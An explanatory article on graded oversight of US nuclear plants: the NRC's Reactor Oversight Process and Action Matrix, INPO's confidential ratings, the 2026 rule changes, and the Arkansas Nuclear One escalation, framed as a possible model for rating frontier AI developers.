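# Graded oversight in nuclear power: the NRC Action Matrix and confidential INPO ratings as models for rating AI developers

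## Who oversees American nuclear plants

Two organisations grade US nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, publishes its grades and uses them to set how much it inspects each reactor. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the plants' owners govern and fund, gives each plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. It shares the rating with a small group of executives and its evaluations with the insurer that covers damage to the plants.

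The NRC Action Matrix and INPO ratings both attach consequences to grades. An assessor turns a finding, such as a pump that would not have started or a control-room crew that skips steps, into a grade on a fixed scale. A poor grade can bring more inspectors, raise the firm's insurance premium, or make its chief executive answer to other chief executives. A magazine's star rating also uses a scale but usually has no such consequences, while an ordinary fine penalizes the breach directly, without grading it.

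The comparison includes bank supervision because American supervisors also give every bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, called CAMELS, which provides a second example of how such ratings work in practice. It includes AI policy because governments are still deciding how to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and could borrow from the two existing nuclear rating systems.

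### Core damage and the accident of 1979

A power reactor boils water to make steam, which drives a turbine. Its fuel is uranium pellets inside long, thin metal tubes (the cladding), and bundles of these tubes make up the core. The pellets heat up as their atoms split, and water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. When something goes wrong, the plant's protective equipment or its operators insert control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction almost at once. Engineers call this sudden shutdown a scram.

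After a scram, the reactor still produces heat, at first several per cent of its full power, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. The plant therefore has to keep water moving over the fuel long after the shutdown. If the water level falls and uncovers the core, the cladding ruptures and the pellets begin to melt, which is called core damage. Core damage need not hurt anyone outside, because a gas-tight containment building surrounds the reactor, but that building is then the last barrier.

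At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The turbine shut down and then the reactor did, in about one second according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. Up to this point the plant had responded as it should. Pressure then rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open. The control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so cooling water escaped as steam without anyone knowing.

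The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level over the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a separate tank that controls the pressure. That level was high. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, they turned off the main coolant pumps because they were vibrating, and cut back the emergency cooling water because it threatened to fill the pressurizer. Both steps would have made sense if water had covered the core, but it didn't, and about half the core melted, according to an older version of the backgrounder.

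The reactor never ran again, but very little radiation got out. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray.

### Core damage frequency

How likely is a chain of failures like that one? Engineers answer with core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated yearly probability of an accident that damages a reactor's fuel. Such accidents are too rare to count, so analysts calculate the figure instead. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that the safeguards standing between that event and the fuel all fail. Then they add up the chains:

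CDF = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of starting event i, and pᵢ is the probability that every safeguard on that path fails.

In a hypothetical example, a plant loses its main feedwater once in ten years. Its backup feedwater fails one time in a thousand, and when both are lost, the crew fails to cool the core by other means one time in ten. The chance of all three failures in a given year is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. If inspectors find that one of the backup pumps has been broken all year, so that the backup would have failed one time in fifty, that chance rises to one in 5,000, a twentyfold increase. The NRC grades many of its inspection findings by estimating an increase of this kind.

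Risks this small still matter across a fleet, because a hundred reactors that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year would average one damaged core a century.

Multiplying the probabilities only works if each one allows for what has already failed. A careless maintenance department can disable the main pump and its backup in the same week, and treating those failures as independent would make the plant look far safer than it is. The probability assigned to the crew's actions is even less certain. At Three Mile Island, trained operators throttled the water that would have saved the core, and it is hard to see how anyone could have reliably estimated the probability of that beforehand. The quality of a plant's management affects nearly every probability in the calculation but is not included as a separate term.

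### The Kemeny Commission and the founding of INPO

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), twelve people led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, delivered its report on 30 October. The report focused on management and training, and blamed people more than equipment, as Physics Today reported in *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*.

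The commission's finding about operator training explains much of what came afterwards. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had trained its control-room staff to the standard that the NRC's rules required, but they still could not tell what was happening to the reactor. The commission judged the standard itself "shallow" and inadequate for the accident, according to Time's *Energy*, an article on the report.

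The Kemeny Commission wanted stricter government standards, but it also told the industry that meeting regulations does not guarantee safety. It said the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". It asked for a programme with standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, checked by independent evaluations, and for a systematic way to gather operating experience from every plant and share it quickly. It suggested that the "recently created" INPO might do this.

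*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) dates INPO's creation to December 1979, two months after the Kemeny Commission reported. The industry had evidently planned the institute before the Kemeny Commission endorsed the idea. The Deepwater Horizon commission was studying INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, and its account remains one of the fuller outside descriptions of the institute.

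### Licensee, regulator, institute, insurer

The licensee is the company that holds the NRC's licence to operate a plant. INPO writes in its part of the NRC's 2026 treaty report, the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, that both organisations regard the licensee as solely responsible for running the plant safely. Neither the NRC nor INPO operates the plant, and the licensee remains responsible even when they rate it well.

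Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and later statutes, the NRC licenses plants, writes the rules, inspects, and punishes breaches. After the Three Mile Island accident, it proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison $155,000, then the legal maximum. In the 1980s it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, after INPO had complained repeatedly about conditions there, including staff sleeping on the job. The authority for resident inspectors dates from 1977, and the Three Mile Island accident led the NRC to expand the programme until each plant had at least two. These inspectors live nearby, work only at that plant, and check daily that the licensee is following the rules.

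INPO is a not-for-profit corporation with no statutory powers. Its 22 members include every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Most of its budget of about $110 million comes from their dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has. It employs about 305 permanent staff, borrows others from the utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time, and expected the industry to lend it some 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. The people on short assignments help evaluate plants that compete with or resemble their own.

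INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of the companies it grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises nuclear regulation, has asked whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO's defenders reasonably reply that an accident at one company's plant hurts all the others. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the public reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. Each of the 22 members therefore has a strong interest in seeing the others held to a high standard. This defence is weaker when a standard would be expensive for all of them, because nobody on the board gains by pressing for it. The board also has a council of outsiders, but its role is only advisory.

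When a member resists, INPO's chief executive talks to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the member's board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

The fourth party, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is much of the reason that last threat is effective. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. It covers a plant's owner for damage on the site, decontamination and income lost while the plant is down. Separate arrangements cover injury and damage to the public. NEIL expects the companies it insures to belong to INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 no company had tried the alternative. It also considers INPO's view of a plant when setting premiums. In 2011 NEIL's staff could look at the ratings in INPO's offices but got no copies. INPO now writes that its members have instructed it to make copies of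 its evaluation reports available to NEIL.

### Compliance, excellence and what the two graders share

The NRC checks whether a licensee complies with federal standards in specific areas. INPO evaluates plants more broadly, against standards that often go beyond the federal ones. Metropolitan Edison's operator training satisfied the regulator's rule, but an evaluator asking whether the crew could handle a confusing accident would have had grounds to mark it down. A plant today can meet every federal requirement and still get a mediocre rating from INPO.

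Pursuing "excellence" is mostly mandatory for INPO's members. When INPO draws lessons from serious events or bad trends, it issues reports at four levels, and members must act on the recommendations in the top two. Its evaluators then check on site whether the fixes worked. INPO also monitors the fleet as a whole. Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. INPO says it traced the equipment-related scrams to four plant systems, including feedwater and main transformers, and pressed for fixes that involved corporate offices and vendors as well as individual plants.

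The NRC and INPO could easily interfere with each other's work, so they keep a written agreement. *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship* (Dircks, 1981), an NRC memorandum, shows that they had one on sharing operating data by June 1981. The current agreement dates from 1 December 2022, and the NRC scheduled the 2026 annual meeting with INPO under that agreement for 26 August.

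The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), an earlier version, details the agency's arrangement with INPO. It is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever its duties require. INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read its evaluation reports at the plant, and NRC managers may read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. NRC staff may also observe a few evaluations a year if the host utility agrees, though normally not in the region where they work. In return, the NRC treats INPO's proprietary documents as confidential and tries to keep them from the public.

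The NRC also agreed to seek correction of problems INPO found only when they were significant to safety and the NRC had no other reasonable way to meet its legal duties. It planned to cut inspections that duplicated INPO's, as long as it could review INPO's programme effectively. In training and construction, it would not cite INPO's documents as a way to satisfy NRC requirements, so that the industry's goals would not become federal rules.

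INPO says it keeps its results confidential because its evaluators depend on plant staff to talk frankly about problems, and staff would stop if outsiders could misuse them. But if INPO learns of something the licensee must report to the NRC, it first tells the utility's managers. If they have not reported a breach of federal regulations, INPO takes responsibility for ensuring that the NRC is told.

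The NRC and INPO share data more freely than judgements. The NRC's grading programme uses operating figures that INPO collects, so plants don't have to report them twice. INPO's short summary of the current agreement lists such data, certain generic documents and the chance to observe evaluations if the member consents. It does not list the right to read evaluation reports, which was explicit in 2007.

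## How the NRC's Action Matrix turns findings into inspections

The NRC has graded operating reactors under the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) since 1 April 2000, when the programme replaced SALP, an older set of scores based on judgement. Under the ROP, the NRC gives a colour to each figure the licensee reports and to each inspection finding, from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red (most serious). The colours place the reactor in one of the five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The column determines how much extra inspection the plant gets and how senior an NRC official its managers must meet.

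Several of these rules changed in 2026. Many older accounts of the system are now wrong about one important rule, the effect of white results.

### Cornerstones and performance indicators

The ROP covers reactor safety, radiation exposure during routine operation, and protection against sabotage. Within these three areas, the NRC grades seven cornerstones. Four belong to reactor safety and follow the order of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. Initiating events are the upsets that start the accident, such as the loss of the feedwater pumps. Mitigating systems are the pumps, valves and power supplies that should then keep the core covered with water. Barrier integrity concerns the fuel cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment building, and emergency preparedness is the licensee's ability to respond if all of these fail. The other three cornerstones are workers' radiation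 exposure, the public's radiation exposure, and security. NRC staff reconsidered this framework in 2026 and kept all of it, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which proposed many of that year's changes.

Each quarter the licensee sends in its performance indicators, which are counts and rates with fixed colour thresholds. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public ones. One is the rate of unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters:

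scram rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours critical

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, and a reactor that operates 80 per cent of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year. A rate of up to 3 scrams per 7,000 critical hours is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 2.6 and stays green. A fourth scram in those hours would raise the rate to 3.5, which is white.

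The indicator for workers' radiation exposure counts the times the licensee loses control of access to a highly radioactive area or a worker receives an unintended dose above a set size. Up to two occurrences are green, three to five are white, and six or more are yellow, with no red level.

The red threshold for scrams is so loose that a reactor would have to scram about once every twelve days of operation to reach it. Most of the other indicators hardly change. NRC staff found that from 2015 to 2024, every indicator that left green did so because of a disturbance to the running plant, which inspectors follow up individually anyway. During that decade, the NRC could learn almost nothing from the other indicators about which plants were weak or strong. In 2025 the staff set out to replace the whole set, but they dropped the idea after the industry replied that the NRC already had access to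 the plant data it needed.

### The screen for minor issues

Inspection findings count for more. Most come from the baseline inspection, which every plant receives regardless of its grades. It took about 2,000 hours a year at a two-reactor site before the roughly 38 per cent cut that the NRC approved in March 2026.

An inspector who notices a problem first asks whether the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard, and whether the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. If a pump breaks through no fault of the licensee, there is no finding, however dangerous the failure. The inspector then asks whether the deficiency is more than minor. The licensee must correct minor deficiencies too, but inspectors normally leave them out of their reports, so these deficiencies never get a colour.

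Before 2026, inspectors separated minor problems from the rest by asking a set of general questions, such as whether a problem could lead to something worse if nobody corrected it. They also compared the problem with a list of worked examples. Inspectors reached different answers, and the NRC's regional offices varied widely in how many green findings they wrote. The gap was widest in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 narrowed it, but NRC staff thought the effect would wear off as the trained inspectors left.

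On 25 March 2026 the Commission, the five presidential appointees who head the NRC, approved a stricter screen in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). A problem is now more than minor only if it had some actual impact, and the staff's proposal defined impact separately for each kind of cornerstone:

- For initiating events, the problem must have disturbed the plant, for example by causing a scram.
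- For mitigating systems and barriers, it must have left equipment inoperable or unavailable. An error in a design calculation also counts if it means nobody can presume that the equipment would work.
- For radiation, the licensee must have had an uncontrolled exposure or release, broken a limit or come realistically close to overexposing someone, or lost a protection such as its ability to measure doses.
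- For emergency planning, the problem must have affected the functions that matter most in a real emergency.
- For security, it must have weakened the licensee's ability to respond to an attack, or seriously compromised its control over who enters.

Suppose inspectors find a backup pump with a badly worn bearing. If the pump would still have run when needed, the licensee has lost only some margin, and the problem is minor under the new screen. An inspector using the old questions could have made it a green finding, because a worn bearing gets worse.

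The new screen should be easier to apply consistently, and it spares both sides long arguments over small matters. Green findings never move a plant to a higher column, so the change appears not to affect the Action Matrix. But it reduces early warning. A written record of worn bearings is evidence about a maintenance department before anything has failed, and much of that evidence will now stay out of public reports. NRC staff listed a possible loss of outside confidence among the drawbacks. The proposal also drew a formal internal objection, which the NRC has not made public.

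### Colouring a finding by its risk

A finding that may be more than minor goes through the significance determination process. The inspector answers screening questions written for the finding's cornerstone and uses the answers to rate easy cases as green or, since the 2026 revision, as minor. If the finding might be worse than green, a risk analyst estimates how much it increased the reactor's core damage frequency.

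| Added core damage frequency, per year | Colour | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Green | Very low |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White | Low |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Moderate |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Red | High |

The NRC made the labels milder in May 2026. It had previously described white as "low to moderate" and yellow as "substantial". Analysts use a second scale, with boundaries ten times lower, for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity early.

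Most faults last for less than a year, so the analyst scales the increase by the time the fault was present:

added core damage frequency = increase while the fault lasts × days / 365

A failed pump might raise core damage frequency by 7 in 100,000 a year. If it was out of action for 30 days, the added frequency is 7/100,000 × 30/365, or about 5.8 in a million, and the finding is white. At 60 days it is about 11.5 in a million, and the finding is yellow. The finding changes from white to yellow at 52 days. An outage of five days or less would make the finding green, and even a full year would not make it red.

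Often nobody knows when the pump broke, so analysts usually assume it failed halfway between its last successful run and the day someone found the fault. If the crew tests the pump every 91 days and it fails a test, analysts assume it was out of service for about 45 days, and the finding is white. If records show that the pump broke right after the previous test, it was out for 91 days, and the finding is yellow.

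A colour can therefore depend on a few days' worth of evidence about a bearing, or on the analyst's very uncertain estimate of the chance that the operators would have prevented core damage by other means. The thresholds between colours are a factor of ten apart, so some errors in the risk estimate don't change the colour. Near a threshold, however, an error of a factor of two is enough to change it, and these estimates can easily be wrong by more than that.

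### Colouring what nobody can quantify

The NRC uses flowcharts and tables to rate findings for which core damage frequency is little use, such as a guard letting a stranger through a gate or a crew misclassifying an emergency. For emergency planning, the reviewer identifies which required function the deficiency affected and how badly. Functions such as classifying the accident and notifying the authorities rank above the rest. Security ratings similarly depend on how far a lapse weakened the plant's defences. Shipments of radioactive material have their own flowcharts. Where no procedure fits, managers can choose a colour using a list of qualitative criteria.

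The designers of the ROP wanted every threshold to have a similar meaning and lead to a similar response, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023). But only judgement supports treating a white security finding as equivalent to a pump failure that adds 5 in a million to core damage frequency. The equivalence is also easy to revise. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (August 2026) removed two conditions that used to make a radiation finding white or worse: a compromised ability to assess doses and a substantial potential for overexposure. Both now indicate only that a finding is more than minor.

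### Contesting a colour

When a finding looks greater-than-green, an NRC review panel agrees on a preliminary colour, and the NRC sends the licensee its reasoning. The licensee can accept the colour, reply in writing, or ask for a regulatory conference, where its engineers present their own evidence and calculations. In the pump example, they might argue that the bearing would have lasted until 50 days before the discovery. If the NRC agreed, the added frequency would fall to 9.6 in a million and the finding would change from yellow to white.

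The NRC then decides the finding's final colour. The finding does not count until that decision, when the NRC backdates it to the first day of the quarter in which inspectors told the licensee about it. The licensee has 30 days to appeal, but only on narrow grounds, such as that the staff departed from their own guidance or ignored evidence about the equipment. The finding continues to count during the appeal.

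### The five columns

The table below follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the chapter of its inspection manual that has governed the Action Matrix since 14 May 2026. Every plant in columns 1 to 4 also receives the baseline inspection.

| Column | Entry | Supplemental inspection | NRC official who meets the licensee | Orders and other actions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
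| 1. Licensee response | All results green, apart from white findings the licensee identified itself | None | None required | None | Not applicable |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any number of other white results | Procedure 95001 | Branch chief or division director | None beyond the inspection | Licensee meets all objectives of 95001 |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow | Procedure 95002 | Regional administrator | None beyond the inspection | Licensee meets all objectives of 95002 |
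| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellows, or one red | Procedure 95003 | Executive director for operations, the NRC's top staff official | Confirmatory action letter; possibly a demand for information or an order, up to shutdown | Licensee meets the objectives of 95003 and inspectors verify the actions in the letter |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Special oversight while shut down | Executive director, and the Commission | Shutdown order | NRC authorises restart |

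Supplemental inspections largely review the licensee's own investigation. After a white result, the licensee has to work out why the problem happened, how far it extends and how to stop it recurring. Inspectors following procedure 95001 check that it has done so. Under procedure 95002, inspectors also independently assess how far the problem extends, and they consider whether weaknesses in safety culture, the staff's shared attitudes to safety, contributed. Under procedure 95003, inspectors examine the breadth and depth of the plant's problems, and the NRC normally makes its own assessment of the plant's safety culture. If the licensee fails to satisfy the inspectors, the findings stay open and the inspectors return.

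Column 4 is much harder to leave than the earlier columns. The licensee normally has to meet with the Commission within six months, and the NRC expects it to arrange an outside assessment of its safety culture. The confirmatory action letter lists the actions the licensee has promised to take, and the plant stays in column 4 until inspectors have verified them, even if every coloured finding has closed. For up to two years after that, the regional office may keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of inspection.

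The NRC places a plant in column 5 when it judges that the licensee can no longer be trusted to run the plant safely, for example because its managers have repeatedly failed to fix significant problems. No number of colour ratings triggers this automatically. The NRC expects a plant to pass through column 4 first but does not require it.

Fines play a small part in the ROP. The NRC relied on them heavily before, although it often imposed them long after the violation and they cost far less than the repairs. It now mostly reserves them for conduct that the colour ratings can't address, such as wilfully misreporting data or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. The system would not work without some penalty for misreporting, because licensees supply the indicator data themselves.

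### What white results no longer do

A plant can now have any number of white results and remain in column 2 of the Action Matrix, and only a yellow result moves it to column 3. Older descriptions also give a number of white results that moves a plant to column 3. This threshold was originally two in the same cornerstone, and the NRC later raised it to three. The October 2024 edition of the manual chapter, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, still set it at three in one cornerstone or one strategic area. The Commission abolished the threshold on 26 January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) for an earlier set of staff proposals.

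Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a law firm's summary, describes the change as a better match between white findings and their significance. That is fair for three findings just above the white boundary, because together they add about 3 in a million, well below the yellow threshold. But three findings of 5 in a million add up to 15 in a million, which would be yellow if a single fault had caused it. Three separate lapses in the same cornerstone are also evidence about how the licensee runs the plant, which one larger lapse may not be. The new rules still partly account for this. When several white results fall in one cornerstone, the licensee must look for shared causes, and inspectors check its answer.

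In the same decision, the Commission stopped counting white findings that licensees identify themselves, to encourage them to look for problems before the equipment is needed. An inspector still reviews the licensee's analysis of each finding, but a plant could have several and remain in column 1. Licensees now have a strong interest in having findings classed as licensee-identified, and the Commission told the staff to define that term clearly. Similarly, under an older exemption, a design error from years ago does not add to a plant's other results if the licensee found it through a voluntary review, fixes it, and could not easily have found it earlier.

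The NRC has also dropped a rule from the 2024 edition that could move a plant from column 3 to column 4 if a cornerstone stayed degraded for more than five consecutive quarters while other white results accumulated. Column 4 still has "repetitive" in its name, but its entry rule no longer includes repetition. A plant that leaves a single yellow result unresolved for years now stays in column 3, although after three years the Commission may invite its managers to a meeting.

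### Management and the cross-cutting areas

The risk calculations have no separate term for the quality of a plant's management. The ROP instead handles it through three cross-cutting areas: human performance, identifying and fixing problems, and whether workers feel free to raise concerns. Inspectors note which area contributed to a finding. Twenty findings in human performance within a year, or twelve in identifying and fixing problems, make a "theme". A theme that appears in three consecutive assessment letters becomes a cross-cutting issue. The timetable is slower for workers' freedom to raise concerns. The NRC can then ask the licensee to assess its safety culture, but neither a theme nor a cross-cutting issue moves the plant to a higher column of the Action Matrix.

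Two of the 2026 changes make it harder for a plant's findings to add up to one of these themes. The stricter screen will produce fewer green findings, and most findings are green. The NRC also dropped a rule that six findings with the same specific cause made a theme. In January the Commission asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds, but the May edition kept them at twenty and twelve. Unless the NRC lowers them, a plant whose managers tolerate many small failures will be less likely than in 2025 to be warned about it through a theme.

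### An invented plant over six quarters

The timing rules are easier to follow with a case. Alder Point is an invented plant with one reactor, operating under the 2026 rules.

In the first quarter, January to March, the reactor has its fourth unplanned scram in a year. With 8,000 critical hours, its scram rate is 3.5, a white result. The licensee submits the figures about three weeks after the quarter ends, and the NRC moves the plant to column 2, counting the white result from 1 January.

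In the second quarter the oldest scram drops out of the calculation, and the rate falls to 2.6. The indicator is green again, but the plant stays in column 2 because the NRC has not yet done the 95001 inspection. To keep the result open, the NRC creates a "parallel" white finding dated 1 April. In June an inspection team discovers the failed pump from the earlier example and warns the licensee at the closing meeting that the finding may be greater-than-green.

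In August, inspectors complete the 95001 inspection and accept the licensee's explanation of the scrams, and Alder Point returns to column 1. At a regulatory conference, the licensee argues that the pump was out of action for only 50 days. The NRC holds to 60 days and in September rates the finding yellow. Because inspectors told the licensee about the pump in June, the finding counts from 1 April, and the NRC places the plant in column 3 from that date. Someone who looked up the plant in late August would therefore have seen it in column 1, although the NRC later decided that it had been in column 3 at the time.

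In the fourth quarter the licensee's engineers find a miswired relay. The NRC rates the finding white but does not count it in the Action Matrix, because the engineers identified the problem themselves. In November the 95002 inspection team concludes that the licensee never seriously considered whether its safety culture contributed to the pump failure, so the yellow finding stays open.

In the fifth quarter the team returns and is satisfied. The yellow finding closes on 10 February, and Alder Point goes back to column 1. In March another inspection ends with a possible greater-than-green finding about emergency planning.

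In May, during the sixth quarter, the NRC rates that finding white and moves the plant to column 2. A 95001 inspection in June closes the finding, and the plant returns to column 1.

If the emergency planning finding in May had been yellow, it would have counted from 1 January, when the pump finding was still open. The two yellow findings would have counted at the same time, even though inspectors closed the first before they raised the second. That would have put the plant in column 4, and it would have needed a 95003 inspection to get out.

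A plant's column reflects unresolved regulatory issues more than its physical condition. The licensee would probably have repaired the pump within days of finding the failure, but Alder Point stayed in column 3 because the NRC was not yet convinced that the licensee understood why the pump had failed.

Plants used to leave the higher columns more slowly because inspection findings counted for at least four quarters, however quickly the licensee dealt with them. The NRC's *Change Notice 23-012* (2023) removed that minimum. Plant histories from before May 2023 therefore include some time in higher columns that the current rules would not impose.

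### Deviations and long shutdowns

Sometimes the response that the matrix prescribes doesn't fit the case, for instance because nobody foresaw that kind of finding when writing the colouring procedures. The NRC can then deviate from the matrix by doing more or less than the column requires, but it cannot use a deviation to change the column itself. The regional office writes a memorandum explaining the case, and the executive director for operations must approve it and inform the Commission. The NRC publishes the memorandum after telling the licensee, and the staff must then consider whether the rules need changing. This seems a sensible way to keep discretion in the system, because managers must take responsibility for using it.

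A plant that is shut down with serious performance problems can leave the matrix and come under a separate process, named after manual chapter 0350. Under the NRC's 2024 edition of the chapter, four conditions must all be met: the plant is in column 4 or 5 or has had a significant operational event; it has shut down or the licensee has committed to shutting it down; a regulatory hold, such as an order, is in effect; and NRC managers decide to use the process. An NRC panel then oversees the plant using a restart checklist, and the licensee needs a letter from the regional administrator before it can restart the reactor. Each quarter, the managers consider whether the plant belongs in column 5. Plants shut down for a long time for reasons unrelated to performance come under another chapter.

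### What the public can see

The NRC's *Action Matrix* web page lists every reactor's column and the results that placed any reactor above column 1. The agency also publishes the indicator figures, the coloured findings and most inspection reports. Each year the regional office reviews the plant's performance over the past twelve months. In that review it also checks its conclusions against INPO's, a step the NRC added after a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant. It then sends the licensee an assessment letter with an inspection plan for about the next two years. The NRC posts the letter online two days after signing it, so that the licensee sees it first. Licensees whose plants have been in column 3 or higher normally have to discuss the results at a formal public meeting.

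Security is the main exception. Since 2004 the NRC has withheld the details of security findings and indicators because they could help an attacker. The cover letters of security inspection reports are public, and under the 2024 edition the NRC also notifies state governors when a security problem moves a plant to a higher column. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-021* (2026) lifted the restriction on the procedure for colouring cybersecurity findings, so outsiders can now read how the NRC assigns those colours.

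The rules may become harder for outsiders to follow. Until 2026 the Commission had to approve many changes to the ROP. It has now told the staff to make such changes themselves and inform the commissioners, in some cases through notes to the commissioners' assistants. Morgan Lewis points out that the NRC does not always release these notes.

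## Arkansas Nuclear One: a plant's path through the Action Matrix

A real escalation can take far longer than the invented one at Alder Point. Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors at Russellville, Arkansas, had a serious accident in March 2013, entered column 4 in March 2015 and left it in June 2018. Entergy, an electricity company that ran several nuclear plants, holds the plant's licence. NRC letters document each step, including the arguments over the colours, and Entergy's financial filings give much of the cost.

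### The accident of 31 March 2013

Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling, and contractors were moving its 525-ton stator, the stationary part of the electrical generator, out of the turbine building. The temporary rig holding it collapsed, killing one person and injuring eight others, as the NRC (2013) reported after a special inspection.

The stator fell about 30 feet into a bay that the two units share. The fall cut Unit 1 off from the grid for six days, according to an inspection report by the NRC (2016). The unit's emergency diesel generators started and powered its safety equipment, but the fall had damaged the cables from another backup diesel generator that served both units. Unit 2 was running at full power when the shock tripped the breaker on one of its coolant pumps, and the reactor scrammed (shut down rapidly).

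The impact also broke a fire main. At Unit 2, the water shorted out electrical switchgear, and the unit lost one of its two supplies of outside power. At Unit 1, the hatch seals meant to keep floodwater out were worn, and water leaked past them and through a partly open drain valve into a room that housed one of the pumps for removing decay heat.

### Two yellow findings

The NRC made the following decisions about the two units.

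| Date | Decision | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2014 | Preliminary colour for the stator drop | Red | Yellow |
| 23 June 2014 | Final colour for the stator drop | Yellow | Yellow |
| 9 September 2014 | Preliminary colour for the flood barriers | Yellow | Yellow |
| 22 January 2015 | Final colour for the flood barriers | Yellow | Yellow |
| 4 March 2015 | Annual assessment letter | Column 4 | Column 4 |
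| 18 June 2018 | Closure of the confirmatory action letter | Column 1 | Column 1 |

The finding concerned Entergy, although the rig belonged to a contractor. Entergy's procedure required the rig to be designed for at least 125 per cent of the load and load-tested in every configuration the crew would use. Entergy approved the design without adequate supporting documents, missed an undersized part in one of the rig's towers, and allowed the lift without the required tests. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination of Two Yellow Findings and Notice of Violation* (2014) describes these failures and the dispute over how much risk they added.

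At Unit 1 the diesels had worked, so the analysts had to estimate whether, if they had failed, the crew could have restored power before the water boiled down to the fuel. The NRC first assumed that the fuel would stay covered for four days and that restoring outside power would take six. Those assumptions gave a core damage probability of 3.8 in 10,000, which is in the red range.

At a regulatory conference on 1 May 2014, Entergy replied that the fuel would have stayed covered for 115 hours and that its staff had set up a temporary connection in 4.4 days, or about 106 hours. That would have been too late by the NRC's first estimate, but it left nine hours to spare by Entergy's. The company put its chance of restoring power in time at 97 per cent and the overall risk at 4.8 in a million, which is within the white range.

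The NRC accepted that recovery was feasible but not that it was so likely. In a real blackout the crew would have had fewer people, worse conditions and no procedure to follow. The NRC settled on a 90 per cent chance of recovery, which lowered its estimate to 6 in 100,000, in the yellow range.

Competent analysts had therefore given the same event three different colours, and the highest estimate was about eighty times the lowest. The result for Unit 2 depended less on the assumptions. Entergy argued for white there too, but the NRC's estimate was 2.8 in 100,000. The one concession the NRC considered reasonable would have lowered that only to 1.2 in 100,000, which was still yellow.

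The change from red to yellow kept Unit 1 out of column 4 for only about eight months. Inspectors following up the leaks had found that flood barriers for safety equipment were badly designed, built or maintained in both the auxiliary building and the emergency diesel fuel storage building. Entergy contested this finding too, at a conference in October 2014, according to its filing for that period. The NRC kept the finding yellow in its *Final Significance Determination of Yellow Finding and Notice of Violation* (2015).

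The NRC counted the drop against the initiating events cornerstone and the flood barriers against the mitigating systems cornerstone. Each unit now had two yellow findings, and the NRC moved both units to column 4, effective from the third quarter of 2014, when it had raised the flood problem. Unit 2 also had a white indicator because it had scrammed three times between December 2013 and April 2014. The indicator was green again by the end of 2014.

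The second yellow finding depended a good deal on chance. The flood barriers were defective before the accident, but the defects were discovered only because a fire main burst. If it had not burst, both units would presumably have stayed in column 3 and received a much narrower inspection.

### What the column 4 inspection examined

Column 4 called for the NRC's broadest supplemental inspection, procedure 95003, but the NRC waited for Entergy, the licensee, to be ready. Entergy spent most of 2015 preparing. That year a spokesman told Talk Business & Politics that "all deficiencies have been addressed" (*Feds say Entergy's Arkansas nuclear reactors need more oversight*), perhaps meaning only the faults behind the coloured findings. Entergy declared the plant ready on 15 January 2016, ten months after the move to column 4.

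A team of 27 inspectors, from all four NRC regions and two headquarters offices, worked at the plant between 25 January and 26 February. A smaller group had watched work during an outage the previous autumn. The NRC had not yet done the supplemental inspections for the individual results, so the team did those as well. Special teams had already investigated the stator accident, but the first supplemental inspection of the resulting finding began almost three years after it.

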